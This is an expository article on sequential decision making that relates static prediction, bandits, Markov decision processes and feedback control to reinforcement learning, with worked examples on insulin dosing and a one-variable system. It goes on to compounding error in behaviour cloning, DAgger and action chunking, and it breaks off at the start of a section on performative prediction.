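# Sequential decision making and static prediction: dynamical models, feedback, and how reinforcement learning relates to optimal control

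## Predicting once and acting over time

Sequential decision making is the problem of choosing a series of actions when each action affects the situation in which the next is chosen. A doctor adjusting a patient's medicine week by week faces this problem, as does a pilot holding a course in wind. Control theory and reinforcement learning both study it. Control theory grew out of engineering and concerns the steering of physical systems such as aircraft and chemical plants. Its branch called optimal control looks for the steering rule with the lowest total cost. Reinforcement learning grew up within artificial intelligence and, in its widest sense, covers methods for finding good actions from experience without being given a full description of the system. Most of machine learning deals with the simpler problem of static prediction, in which a program guesses an unknown quantity from known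 ones and the guess has no effect on the next case. The theory of static prediction is short and well understood, and acting over time is difficult largely because the assumptions of that theory stop holding.

### Forecasting blood sugar

A clinic might want to forecast blood sugar. For each past patient, it has a list of measurements x (fasting glucose, weight, the meal, and the insulin dose) and the blood sugar y that a nurse measured two hours after the meal. Supervised learning uses n such pairs to construct a rule f that predicts y from a new x. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), a textbook on both prediction and control, starts from the usual assumption that the pairs are drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution.

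A loss function puts a number on each mistake. It might be the squared difference between guess and truth, or simply 1 when the forecast falls on the wrong side of a danger threshold and 0 otherwise. The quantity the clinic cares about is the risk R[f], the average loss of f over the whole distribution, which nobody can compute because nobody has the whole distribution. What the clinic can compute is the average loss on its own records:

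R_S[f] = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Empirical risk minimisation chooses the rule in a given family that minimises this sample average. It works well to the extent that the sample average is close to the risk.

Suppose the clinic fixed its rule before looking at the records. The n losses are then independent, with a common mean and variance σ². Variances of independent variables add, so the sum of the losses has variance nσ² and their average has variance σ²/n. The typical error of the average is therefore σ/√n. If the losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality also bounds the probability that the true risk exceeds the sample average by ε or more, which is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this bound to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk is at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) above the sample average. The bound halves when n quadruples,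 so at 95% confidence the true error rate is at most 3.9 percentage points above the sample error rate with 1,000 patients, and at most 1.9 points above it with 4,000.

But the clinic picks the best-scoring rule from many candidates, and that rule may have scored best by luck. Hardt and Recht therefore require the guarantee to hold for every candidate at once. If the family has |F| members, the chance that at least one of them looks misleadingly good is at most |F| times the chance for a single one. The bound on the gap becomes √((ln|F| + ln(1/δ))/(2n)), which depends on the family's size only through its logarithm. With a million candidate rules and the same 1,000 patients, the bound rises from 3.9 points to 9.2. A modest set of records can therefore rank a very large number of rules, including rules that no one has ever used on a patient.

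That economy depends on three premises.

- The cases the rule meets in use come from the distribution that produced the training data. R[f] is an average over that distribution and no other, so a rule fitted on adults carries no guarantee on a children's ward. Hardt and Recht point out that real populations shift with time and place, and then, as is common in learning theory, set the matter aside.
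- Predictions do not alter later data. The next patient has to be a fresh draw whatever the clinic forecast for the last one. According to *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), which deals with public policy for learning systems, many deployed systems combine supervised predictors with hand-designed rules that act on the predictions over and over, and in such systems feedback does arise.
- Every example shows the right answer. Because y stands in the record next to x, the clinic can work out what any rule would have lost on that patient. This is the premise that lets the same thousand patients score a million candidates.

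### Choosing one dose

Suppose the clinic now has to choose a dose as well as make a forecast. A patient arrives with measurements x, the doctor picks one of five insulin doses, and a nurse takes a reading two hours later. The cost is 0 if blood sugar is in the safe range and 1 if it is outside. Then an unrelated patient comes in. This is a contextual bandit. The measurements are the context, and "bandit" comes from slot machines, where a player also has to find out by trying which machine pays. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a contextual bandit as a problem in which the next context depends on neither the action nor the previous context.

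Here the record no longer contains the right answer. Foster and Rakhlin's *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses nearly this example throughout. The doctor observes the effect of the treatment she prescribed but never the counterfactuals, the effects of the treatments she did not prescribe. For a patient who received dose three, the clinic knows the cost of that dose but not of the other four, so it cannot score a rule that would have given that patient dose four.

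If the clinic assigns the five doses at random to 1,000 patients, each dose gets about 200 of them, and the 95% bound on a single dose's average cost widens from 3.9 points to 8.7. That is tolerable. But a doctor who always gives dose three improves only her estimate for that dose, even after a million patients. To learn about the other four, she must sometimes give a dose that currently looks second best, and weigh what she learns against what the present patient loses. This is the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Random assignment also frees the data from confounding, the hidden reasons why particular patients ended up with particular doses, as the notebook *Sequential Decision-Making Under Stochastic Uncertainty* mentions.

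Whether a bandit is already a sequential problem is partly a matter of definition. The doses do not affect which patients arrive, but each dose changes what the clinic knows, which affects how well it chooses next week. Powell, in *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs*, argues that this knowledge is part of the problem's state, and objects to a tutorial that describes bandits as having no state. The disagreement matters less than it may seem, since both sides accept that the clinic's choices do not change the outside world. Foster and Rakhlin regard the theory of exploration as essentially complete for problems of this kind, and see problems that unfold over many steps as the frontier.

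### Dosing for a month

Now let the same patient come back every day for thirty days. Today's dose changes tonight's blood sugar, and through it tomorrow's measurements, so the next x is no longer a fresh draw. A dynamical model describes how it arises:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

Here x(t) is the state at step t, u(t) the action, and w(t) the disturbance, a random or unmodelled influence such as an unplanned snack. The letter f now stands for the dynamics, the rule that produces the next state. (Control engineers call u the input, whereas in supervised learning the input is x, which causes a good deal of confusion between the fields.)

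The state is the set of variables that, together with the coming actions and disturbances, determine what happens next. In Hardt and Recht's model of a flying object, over a short time step Δ, the position changes by Δ times the velocity, and the velocity changes by Δ/m times the sum of propeller force and wind, where m is the mass. The state here is position and velocity together. Position alone is not enough, because two drones at the same point may be moving in opposite directions. Given the current state, the earlier past adds nothing to a forecast of the next state, which is called the Markov property.

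Authors differ on whether the Markov property is an assumption about the world. Murphy notes that it loses no generality, since the state can always include the entire history. Powell goes further and rejects the common remark that a system "can be made Markovian" by adding variables. He argues that if variables were missing, what the modeller had was never the state. Under either view, the modeller still has to decide what to include. For the patient, today's glucose is not enough if yesterday's long-acting insulin is still working, so the state must also include the amount still active. The disturbances must also be independent from one day to the next. An infection that raises blood sugar for a week violates this, and the modeller can fix it by making the infection part of the state.

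A Markov decision process describes the same model using probabilities instead of an explicit disturbance. It replaces f with P(x′ | x, u), the probability that the next state is x′ given present state x and action u, found by adding up the probabilities of all disturbances w for which f(x, u, w) = x′. Both forms give the same expected costs, but some problems are easier to write with probabilities. Hardt and Recht borrow an example from the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas, in which a machine has ten conditions from broken (1) to excellent (10). Using the machine may worsen its condition but never improves it, while repairing it always returns it to 10. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) observe in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* that reinforcement learning researchers usually write the probabilities, while control engineers usually write a deterministic function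 plus a disturbance.

A good state also keeps the problem small. With five possible doses each day, a 30-day month allows 5³⁰, or about 9 × 10²⁰, dose sequences. But if ten bands of blood sugar formed an adequate state, 10 × 10 × 5 = 500 transition probabilities would be enough to describe the effects of all of them.

### Policies, horizons and discounting

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, or for each history of states and actions, and it may use only what the decision maker has observed by then. The horizon T is the number of steps over which costs count, here thirty. Writing c(x, u) for the cost of taking action u in state x, the full sequential problem is to find the policy that minimises the expected total cost

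E[c(x(0), u(0)) + c(x(1), u(1)) + … + c(x(T−1), u(T−1))]

The important change from the bandit is that costs are summed over time. A large evening dose may produce a fine reading at bedtime and a dangerous low before dawn, and a rule that compares doses by the bedtime reading alone will favour it. After a bad night, the clinic also has to work out which of several earlier doses caused it, a problem called credit assignment. The expected total cost from a given state onward is called that state's value, and methods for computing optimal policies work mainly with this quantity. Hardt and Recht stress that engineers choose cost functions, partly to express what they want and partly to keep the problem solvable. In the clinic, somebody has to decide how much worse a low reading is than a high reading equally far from the target.

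Some problems have no natural end, and the total cost over infinitely many steps can be infinite for every policy. One remedy is to minimise the average cost per step, which Hardt and Recht call deceptively difficult. The more popular remedy is discounting, which multiplies the cost at step t by γᵗ, for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If no single cost exceeds C, the total is then at most C/(1 − γ). Murphy interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the process stops at each step, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to an expected run of 100 steps. Discounting also changes the goal by making earlier rewards worth more. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. At γ = 0 only the immediate cost counts, and the month-long dosing problem reduces to picking one dose at a time.

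Much of the apparent difference between control theory and reinforcement learning is vocabulary. Murphy and Vernade et al. both translate between the two sets of terms, and their translations agree on the main ones.

| Control theory | Reinforcement learning | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| plant | environment | the system that the actions affect |
| state, x | state, s | the variables that determine what happens next |
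| input or control, u | action, a | what the decision maker chooses |
| controller, feedback law | policy | the rule for choosing |
| plant model with disturbance | transition probabilities | how the next state arises |
| cost, to minimise | reward, to maximise | a reward is a negative cost |
| cost-to-go | value | expected total from a state onward |
| open loop | fixed action sequence | acting without looking at the state |
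| closed loop | policy that reads the state | acting on what one observes |

### A one-variable example

The smallest system with all of these features has a single number as its state:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

The state x is the distance from a target at zero. The disturbances w(t) are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Without action or noise, a deviation grows by a fifth at each step. If x(t) = 5 and the action is −2, the next state has mean 4 and standard deviation 1. When the system is written as a Markov decision process with normally distributed noise, the next state is normal with mean 1.2x + u and variance 1.

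The next state is almost trivial to predict. The best forecast is 1.2x + u, and its expected squared error is 1 whatever the actions were. But if each step costs x², the actions greatly affect the total cost. If u is always zero, the expected cost grows by a factor of about 1.44 per step. Because the cost has no upper limit, discounting does not guarantee a finite total, which here requires a discount factor γ below 1/1.44, or about 0.69. With γ = 0.9, doing nothing has an infinite expected discounted cost, even though the forecasts are as accurate as possible.

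## Feedback and why a fixed plan is not enough

Without control, the running example drifts away from its target, however well anyone forecasts it. A decision maker can choose actions to correct the drift in two ways. In open-loop control, she chooses the whole sequence u(0), u(1), …, u(T−1) at the start and carries it out without observing the state again. In closed-loop control, or feedback control, she observes the state at each step and uses a policy to choose an action. Do the Math's *The Magic of Feedback* (2026) compares open-loop control to threading a needle when one person holds the thread, another holds the needle, and neither may look, touch or communicate. Doss-Gollin's *Sequential Decision Problems* gives the example of a homeowner deciding how high to raise a house to protect it from floods. She can fix every elevation for decades ahead today, or wait to see how fast the sea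 rises.

A plan is a policy that ignores the state, so the best policy never does worse than the best plan and sometimes does better.

### When a plan is as good as a policy

Suppose first that the model is exact and there are no disturbances. Bertsekas (2019) notes in *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control* that the starting state and the sequence of actions then determine every later state. In the running example without noise, starting at 5 and following the policy u = −0.8x, the states are 5, 2, 0.8, 0.32 and the actions are −4, −1.6, −0.64. Applying the same actions in order, without observing the state, produces exactly the same states. Since every policy produces one sequence of actions from a given start, the best fixed plan does as well as the best policy.

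There are also far fewer plans than policies. A problem with ten states, ten actions and four steps has 10⁴ plans and 10³¹ policies (Atanasov, *Markov Decision Processes*). So if nothing is random and the model is right, it makes sense to search over plans.

Now put the noise back and start at x(0) = 0. Each disturbance grows by a factor of 1.2 per step after it arrives, so after t steps the variance of the state is

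1 + 1.44 + 1.44² + … + 1.44ᵗ⁻¹ = (1.44ᵗ − 1)/0.44

After 20 steps this is about 3,338, a standard deviation of 58. That is the figure for doing nothing, but it is also the figure for every plan, because actions chosen in advance are constants. They shift the mean of the state and leave its variance alone. Under u = −0.8x, by contrast, the system becomes x(t+1) = 0.4x(t) + w(t). If v is the variance now, the next variance is 0.16v + 1, which settles at 1/0.84, or about 1.19. (The gain 0.8 is a convenient choice here; the gain that minimises a given cost comes later.)

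Atanasov's lecture lists a linear quadratic Gaussian case as another in which open-loop and closed-loop control perform equally. The running example has linear dynamics and can have normal noise and a quadratic cost, but there a plan fixed at time 0 does not perform as well as closed-loop control. A procedure that computes a new plan at every step from the state just observed, and carries out only the plan's first action, does perform equally, but it already uses feedback.

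The fixed list of actions also handles errors in the model worse than the policy does. Suppose the true coefficient is 1.25 but the planner assumed 1.2. Without noise, the list of actions computed above leaves the state at 0.95 after five steps and at 25.5 after twenty. The policy u = −0.8x multiplies the state by 0.45 instead of 0.4 at each step, leaving it at 0.09 after five. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Control* describes the same problem in a robot arm whose controller never measures the arm's angle. If the arm starts 10 degrees off, it stays 10 degrees off, and if the motor responds 1.5 times as strongly as the model assumes, the arm swings 1.5 times as far as it should.

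Engineers exploit this tolerance. Slides from Texas A&M University give the example of Black's feedback amplifier, an electronic circuit whose raw gain A may lie anywhere from 5,000 to 15,000. The circuit subtracts a hundredth of its output from its input, which makes the overall gain A/(1 + 0.01A). The overall gain is therefore about 98 when A is 5,000 and 99 when A is 15,000. The drawback is that the gain depends almost entirely on the fraction fed back, so a small error in that fraction changes the gain by nearly the same percentage.

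Feedback also helps in problems with no target to hold. In Atanasov's example, a chess player meets a stronger opponent in a two-game match, with sudden death if the score is level. Bold play wins a game with probability 0.45 and otherwise loses. Timid play draws with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses. If she fixes her style for both games beforehand, her best chance of winning the match is 0.43. If she plays bold but switches to timid whenever she is ahead, Atanasov's formula gives 0.54 (he rounds it to 0.5). She becomes the favourite to win the match, despite being the weaker player in each game, only because she can look at the score before the second game.

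*Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) gives a general bound on how much feedback can improve on the best fixed plan. Under fairly weak assumptions, the improvement is at most a non-decreasing function of the mutual information between the actions and the states, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For a fixed plan, the mutual information is zero.

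### Stability

Stability makes precise the idea that a policy "holds" the state near its target. A target is an equilibrium under a policy if, without disturbances, a state that starts there stays there. It is stable if states that start near it remain near it, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. With ongoing disturbances the state never settles, so we instead require it to stay close to the target on average or with high probability.

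Simulation can test stability from only finitely many starting points, but a Lyapunov function can establish it for every starting point. It is a function U of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never increases from one step to the next under the policy. U acts as a measure of distance from the target. Because U never increases, a trajectory that starts where U is small cannot reach a state where U is large.

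For the running example, we can use U(x) = x². Under u = −0.8x without noise, the next value is (0.4x)² = 0.16x², so U falls by 84% at every step from any starting point, which proves that the target is asymptotically stable. For a general gain k, with u = −kx, the next value is (1.2 − k)²x², which is smaller than x² exactly when k lies between 0.2 and 2.2. The same check shows that with k = 0.8, the system remains stable even if the model's coefficient of 1.2 is wrong, as long as the true coefficient lies between −0.2 and 1.8.

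With noise of variance 1, the expected next value of U is 0.16x² + 1. This is below x² only when x² exceeds 1.19, the level at which the variance settled earlier. Above that level, the policy reduces U by more than the noise adds on average.

Finding a Lyapunov function is usually difficult. Vernade and colleagues say it takes skill and experience, and there is no general method. Linear systems are an exception because quadratic functions suffice. If the costs are also quadratic and there is no noise, the optimal cost-to-go is a Lyapunov function, because it falls at each step by exactly that step's cost.

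### When the action has a limit

So far the policy could push as hard as it liked. Real valves open only so far, and a safe insulin dose has a ceiling. Suppose |u| ≤ 1, and leave out the noise. For a positive state the strongest possible correction is u = −1, so the best the next state can be is 1.2x − 1. Subtracting 5 from both sides gives

x(t+1) − 5 = 1.2 (x(t) − 5)

Under full effort, the gap between the state and 5 grows by a fifth at each step, on either side of 5. A state that starts at 4.9 returns to zero in 22 steps, but one that starts at 5.1 is at 8.8 after 20 steps and still climbing. No policy can bring back a state that is past 5 or below −5. Hu and Lin (2001), in *Null Controllability*, call the set of states that limited actions can steer to the origin the null controllable region. Here it is the open interval from −5 to 5, and x² is a Lyapunov function only inside it.

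Normally distributed noise makes this worse because the disturbances are unbounded, so eventually a run of them pushes the state so far out that it never returns. The limit on the action is also reached often, since the unrestricted policy u = −0.8x gives an action larger than 1 about a quarter of the time.

*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), the printed version of a 1989 lecture, points out that bounded control cannot stabilise an unstable system from every starting state. Its examples are aircraft that designers made unstable on purpose, for efficiency and agility, and that can fly only because computers correct them continuously. The Swedish JAS-39 Gripen crashed on landing in one of its first test flights in 1989. Press reports at the time of the lecture attributed the crash to control laws that became unstable when the control surfaces reached their maximum speed. In Stein's simulations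 of the American X-29, another unstable aircraft, the aircraft follows small commands, but a slightly larger one makes it diverge.

### What feedback can spoil

A bad plan applied to a stable system does limited damage because errors don't keep growing. But feedback can make a stable system unstable. For example, a loudspeaker too close to its microphone squeals because the system amplifies the sound again on each trip around the loop.

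The MIT arm shows the mechanism in numbers. With the motor off, the arm stays where it is, so an error of 10 degrees neither grows nor shrinks. Now let the controller correct a fraction β of the error it reads. If the reading is fresh, the next error is (1 − β) times the present one, and β = 1.2 gives 10, −2, 0.4: a slight overshoot and then quick convergence. If the reading is one step old, the rule becomes

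e(t+1) = e(t) − β e(t−1)

and the same β = 1.2 gives 10, 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1. The controller keeps correcting an error that has already gone, and the swings grow without end. The delayed loop is unstable for any β above 1. Its best setting is β = 1/4, at which the error roughly halves at each step. With one more step of delay and the same gain, the error shrinks by only about 23% per step.

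Delay makes a high gain dangerous here. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2026) recall in *Some remarks on positive/negative feedback* that the corresponding continuous-time system with no delay is stable at every positive gain.

An unstable system is squeezed from both sides, since too little gain also fails. For the running example with u = −k times an old reading, the figures are:

| Age of the reading | Gains k that stabilise the system | Variance of the state at k = 0.8 |
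|---|---|---|
| current | 0.2 to 2.2 | 1.19 |
| one step | 0.2 to 1 | 5.0 |
| two steps | 0.2 to 0.57 | grows without limit |

Once the reading is five steps old, no gain works. A controller that also stores its recent actions can still work, because it can estimate the current state from them and the old reading.

Balancing a stick on a fingertip is the same problem. A shorter stick falls faster, and the hand responds with a delay. In *Feedback Fundamentals*, Åström (2020) calculates that, with a human reaction lag of 0.07 seconds, the stick must be longer than about half a metre. A camera-based system with a lag of 0.02 seconds could balance one as short as 4 centimetres. Stein reaches nearly the same human limit, a foot and a half, by a different argument.

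Feedback also carries measurement errors into the control. If the sensor in the running example has independent noise of variance 1, the policy corrects for deviations that are not real, and the variance of the state rises from 1.19 to 1.95. Controllers that estimate the state from noisy readings can be fragile in other ways, which a later section covers.

Even with a perfect sensor, a controller that suppresses slow disturbances more strongly amplifies faster ones, and the trade-off is worse if the system is unstable to begin with. Åström compares this to a water bed. Stein used this law, which goes back to the engineer Hendrik Bode, to explain why several teams had failed to meet the military standard for the X-29 aircraft. The standard required a phase margin of 45 degrees, meaning that the loop had to stay stable with up to an eighth of a cycle of extra lag. Stein's design, shaped by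 the law, reached 35 degrees, and the aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed the specification.

### Other things people call feedback

Under the rule u = −0.8x, the action u changes with the observed state x, but the rule stays the same. Control engineers call this feedback, and it operates within a run.

Machine-learning researchers often use "feedback" in a different sense. *Algorithmic Foundations of Interactive Learning* (2025), a university course, describes systems that receive feedback from their environment or users and adjust their behaviour in response. In the running example, such a learner might run the system for 100 steps with gain 0.8, add up the cost, try 0.9, and keep whichever gain had the lower cost. The rule changes between runs. A learner could also tune a fixed plan this way, improving it from run to run, and the plan would still be open loop within each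 run.

The two kinds of adjustment can happen together. In the adaptive control that Vernade and colleagues describe, an inner loop acts on the state while an outer loop revises the inner loop's gains during the same run. In their demonstration, the friction in a simulated joint suddenly drops by a factor of 100, and the outer loop retunes the controller quickly enough that it keeps following its reference. The outer loop is also a feedback loop, so it has its own gain and delay and can overshoot.

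Doss-Gollin calls the reward at each step "feedback". A reward of −x² shows how far the state is from the target but not on which side, so a controller that received only the latest reward could not determine which way to push.

When developers fine-tune a language model on people's judgements of its answers, a person acts as the cost function by scoring an answer or picking the better of two. The developers use these ratings to change the model's parameters. After this training, the model answers users without any rating, but it does react to what each user writes, which is feedback in the engineer's sense.

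## How actions change the data a learner sees

A forecaster can usually assume that new cases will resemble the training data, that predictions won't affect later cases, and that every training example includes the right answer. All three assumptions fail for a policy that acts over time. The first failure is easiest to see when a policy is trained to copy an expert.

### Copying an expert

Behaviour cloning treats control as static prediction. A developer records the states an expert visits and the actions the expert takes there, then fits a rule that predicts the action from the state. This requires neither a cost function nor exploration. But the records contain only states that the expert's own actions led to. After one mistake, the clone may reach a state missing from the records, where its next action is little better than a guess.

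Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the horizon. The argument is short. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let e(t) be the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert at the state the expert reaches at step t. The average of e(t) over the T steps is e, the error rate that a developer would measure on fresh expert data. Now run the clone and the expert from the same start with the same disturbances. Until the clone makes its first mistake, both are in the same state, so the probability that the first mistake falls on step t is at most e(t). After that mistake the clone loses at most 1 per step, so at most T in total. Adding up over all possible times of the first mistake gives

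extra cost ≤ T × [e(1) + … + e(T)] = eT²

For the patient who needs thirty daily doses, suppose the clone has an error rate of 1%. If a doctor corrected the patient's course every evening, the clone would make 0.3 mistakes on average over the thirty days. Without these corrections, the bound allows 9 days outside the safe range. In the worst case, where the clone never recovers from its first mistake, the expected number of such days is 4.2 over thirty days and 15.2 over sixty, so doubling the length of treatment multiplies it by 3.6.

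The same thing happens in the running example. An expert who follows u = −0.8x keeps the variance of the state at 1.19, so the state is more than 3 from the target on only 0.6% of steps. Suppose a clone matches the expert perfectly up to a distance of 3 and does nothing beyond it. Its error rate on the expert's states is only 0.6%. But when the clone controls the system, it takes about 200 steps on average for a disturbance to push the state past 3, where the drift increases the distance by a fifth each step and carries the state away for good.

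### Asking the expert again

The argument above used the learner's error rate on states the expert visits. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) instead uses its error rate on states the learner itself visits. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert at a fraction e of those states, and that a single wrong action, followed by the expert's actions, adds at most u to the total cost. If the expert first acts at all T steps and the learner then takes over one step at a time, beginning with step 1, each handover changes the cost only if the two disagree at that step, and then by at most u. After T handovers the learner is acting alone, and the extra cost is at most uTe.

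How much this helps depends on u. If the expert cannot recover from a single mistake, u is about T and the bound is as bad as before. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays constant and the bound grows only in proportion to T. The expert can recover in the running example. An action that is off by 1 displaces the state by 1, and under the expert the displacement then falls to 0.4, 0.16 and so on, so the displacements add up to less than 1.67 however long the run.

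To get a low error rate on the learner's own states, the developer needs training data from those states. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects it in rounds:

1. The expert demonstrates, and the developer fits a first policy.
2. That policy acts, while the expert writes down what she would have done in each state it reaches.
3. The developer adds these answers to all the earlier data, fits a new policy and returns to step 2.

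After the last round, the developer keeps the policy that did best in validation. Ross and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data in each round, about uT rounds (ignoring logarithmic factors) are enough to produce a policy whose extra cost is at most uTe plus a constant, where e is the error rate of the best single policy in the family on all the states collected. That rate can be higher than the error rate on the expert's states alone, because one policy now has to fit both the ordinary states and those reached through mistakes. The method beat earlier ones on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert.

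This approach requires an expert to be available to label states, including bad ones. In the clinic, the half-trained rule would have to dose real patients while a doctor recorded the doses she would have preferred.

### When a longer task costs nothing extra

For about a decade, most theorists thought the quadratic growth was unavoidable when learning from recordings alone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of it came from how the analysis measured errors.

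The bound eT² contains T twice because a clone with an error rate of e per step errs somewhere in the run with probability up to eT, and such an error can then raise the total cost by T. Foster and colleagues directly control the probability of erring anywhere in the run by cloning with the log loss, which is ln(1/p) when the rule gave probability p to the expert's action. Minimising the sum of these losses chooses the rule that makes the recorded runs, taken whole, most probable, since the dynamics contribute the same factor for every rule. Language models learn to predict the next word with the same loss.

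Their proof also avoids paying for the change of distribution. The probability that clone and expert disagree somewhere in a run is the same whichever of them is acting, because the two runs coincide until the first disagreement. With n recorded runs, a finite family F of candidate rules and a total reward between 0 and R, the clone's shortfall is, with probability at least 1 − δ,

at most 8R × ln(2|F|/δ) / n

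The bound on the clone's loss depends on the number of steps T only through R, the maximum total reward. With 1,000 expert runs, a million candidate rules and 95% confidence, the clone loses at most 14% of R, whether the task has thirty steps or three thousand. If every step can earn 1, then R = T and the bound grows linearly with T. This linear rate is the best possible. Foster and colleagues constructed a problem with two states and two actions in which every method, even one that can query the expert while learning, loses at least a constant times T/n, where n is the number of expert runs.

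The result assumes that the expert is deterministic, that the family contains the expert's rule, and that the clone uses the same parameters at every step. If the expert randomises, the bound weakens to roughly T√(ln|F|/n). If the clone has a separate rule for each step, ln|F| itself grows with T, so the quadratic growth returns and DAgger regains its advantage on tasks where the expert can recover.

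In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the horizon. By contrast, *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) finds strong horizon dependence for cloning, and weaker dependence for DAgger, in tasks where the learner's family does not contain the expert's rule. It tentatively concludes that errors compound more because of this poor fit than because of a shortage of data. That seems plausible, but it is a problem in practice because nobody can check that the family contains the expert's rule.

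### Actions on a continuous scale

All the bounds so far treat each action as either right or wrong. That makes sense for five fixed insulin doses or for words, but a steering angle can be slightly wrong. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) give a simple example in which a learner estimates a smooth function on an interval from n exact samples. Its error can be of order 1/n, yet the probability of matching the function's value exactly at a new point is zero. The error rate e is then 1, and the bound eT² is useless. The size of the error and its effect on the system matter instead.

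Their main theorem concerns stable systems, in which the effect of any disturbance decays geometrically whether or not the expert is in control. The expert is smooth and deterministic. Even so, for some of these problems, every method that learns only from the recordings and returns a similarly smooth policy (deterministic, or with the same random noise in every state) has an execution error of at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ times the achievable training error, up to a fixed ceiling, where T is the number of steps. Over 200 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 17,000.

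The mechanism fits in a system with two state variables, x₁ and x₂. With the parameter in their construction set to one half, the first variable follows one of two laws, and the learner does not know which:

x₁(t+1) = 1.5 x₁(t) + 0.75 x₂(t) + u₁(t)
x₁(t+1) = −0.875 x₁(t) + 0.75 x₂(t) + u₁(t)

If nobody acts, both systems settle to zero. The first law multiplies x₁ by 1.5 at each step, but x₂ responds to x₁ and pulls it back. The expert knows which law applies and chooses u₁ to make the next x₁ zero, by subtracting 0.75x₂ and correcting for x₁. In the demonstrations, x₁ is always zero, so the recordings show the subtraction of 0.75x₂ but not the correction for x₁, which is −1.5x₁ under the first law and +0.875x₁ under the second.

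A clone that copies the visible part removes the link through which x₂ stabilized x₁, so it has to control x₁ itself. If it adds a·x₁, the size of any error in x₁ is multiplied at each step by |1.5 + a| in one system and |−0.875 + a| in the other. The larger factor is smallest at a = −0.3125, where both are about 1.19. No choice of a therefore stabilizes both systems, and even at this value an error of 0.001 can reach 0.17 within thirty steps. Applying no control would have been safe, but it would not have imitated the expert. In the full construction, the small initial error comes from a curved part of the expert's rule that finite data cannot determine exactly.

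In a simulation of such a system, the cloned policy controlled the system worse as training went on, even though its validation loss fell. Purely random actions did better than every learned policy.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable without control, the error grows exponentially with T for every method that uses recordings alone, even if the policy can take any form. The proof needs a state with many variables, so it does not cover the one-variable running example. They also show that a learner who knows the dynamics can avoid this growth by using only policies that stabilise them. Plain cloning works too if the expert's states are spread out in every direction, with an error that grows only in proportion to T. Noise in the demonstrations can therefore help by showing how the expert corrects deviations.

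Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, connect this work to the log-loss results. They round each continuous action to one of finitely many values, as many robot models do, so that an action can again be counted as right or wrong. If the system is stable and the learned policy's action probabilities change smoothly with the state, the shortfall grows only polynomially in T. Bins of fixed width suit a deterministic expert, but with a rounding scheme learned from data, the average error on the expert's states can be tiny while the policy still loses a constant amount at every step when it is run.

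The results differ mainly in what counts as an error:

| Method | Main assumptions | Extra cost over T steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, error rate e on the expert's states | cost of at most 1 per step | at most eT² |
| DAgger, error rate e on the learner's states | expert answers questions; one mistake costs at most u | about uTe |
| Cloning with log loss, n runs | deterministic expert inside the family; same parameters at every step | about T ln\|F\|/n |
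| Smooth cloning of continuous actions | unknown dynamics; expert data confined to few directions | can reach 1.05ᵀ times the training error, up to a ceiling |
| Cloning of rounded actions with log loss | stable system; smoothly varying random policy | about T√(ln\|F\|/n) + T² × rounding error |

One remedy in robotics is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a block of actions from one observation and carries out some or all of them before observing again. This gives up feedback for several steps at a time. One explanation for why it helps is that a cloned policy that observes less often has fewer chances to react badly to its own errors. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) shows that long enough blocks prevent errors from growing exponentially, provided the uncontrolled system shrinks deviations at a fixed rate.

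Evidence from 2026 suggests that compounding error is real in simulated robot tasks but is only one of several reasons why action chunking helps. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, injected small errors into the actions of simulated robot arms on twelve tasks and measured whether the deviations grew. Most measurements were too small or too noisy to classify. Among the rest, growth was more common than shrinkage, and having the policy observe again at every step rarely turned growth into shrinkage. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, matched chunking on ninety simulated tasks with a policy that chose one action at a time from an old observation. The human demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from what the camera had shown ten steps earlier, so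 a clone that sees only the present learns the wrong relationship. They also credit chunking with an effect like averaging several models.

Many robots pass a cloned policy's output to a simple controller that drives the joints, and this controller also affects the error. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) includes the controller's gain in its error analysis.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

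A cloned policy changes its own inputs by acting, and a forecast can also change the data when people act on it. If a bank charges a customer a higher interest rate because it estimates that they are likely to default, the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They replace the fixed distribution of supervised learning with D(θ), the distribution of cases that results when the bank uses a model with parameters θ. A model's performative risk is its average loss on D(θ).

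The best model can be defined in two ways, and the two definitions can give different models. A model is performatively stable if, on the data that results from deploying it, no other model does better, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that results from deploying that model.

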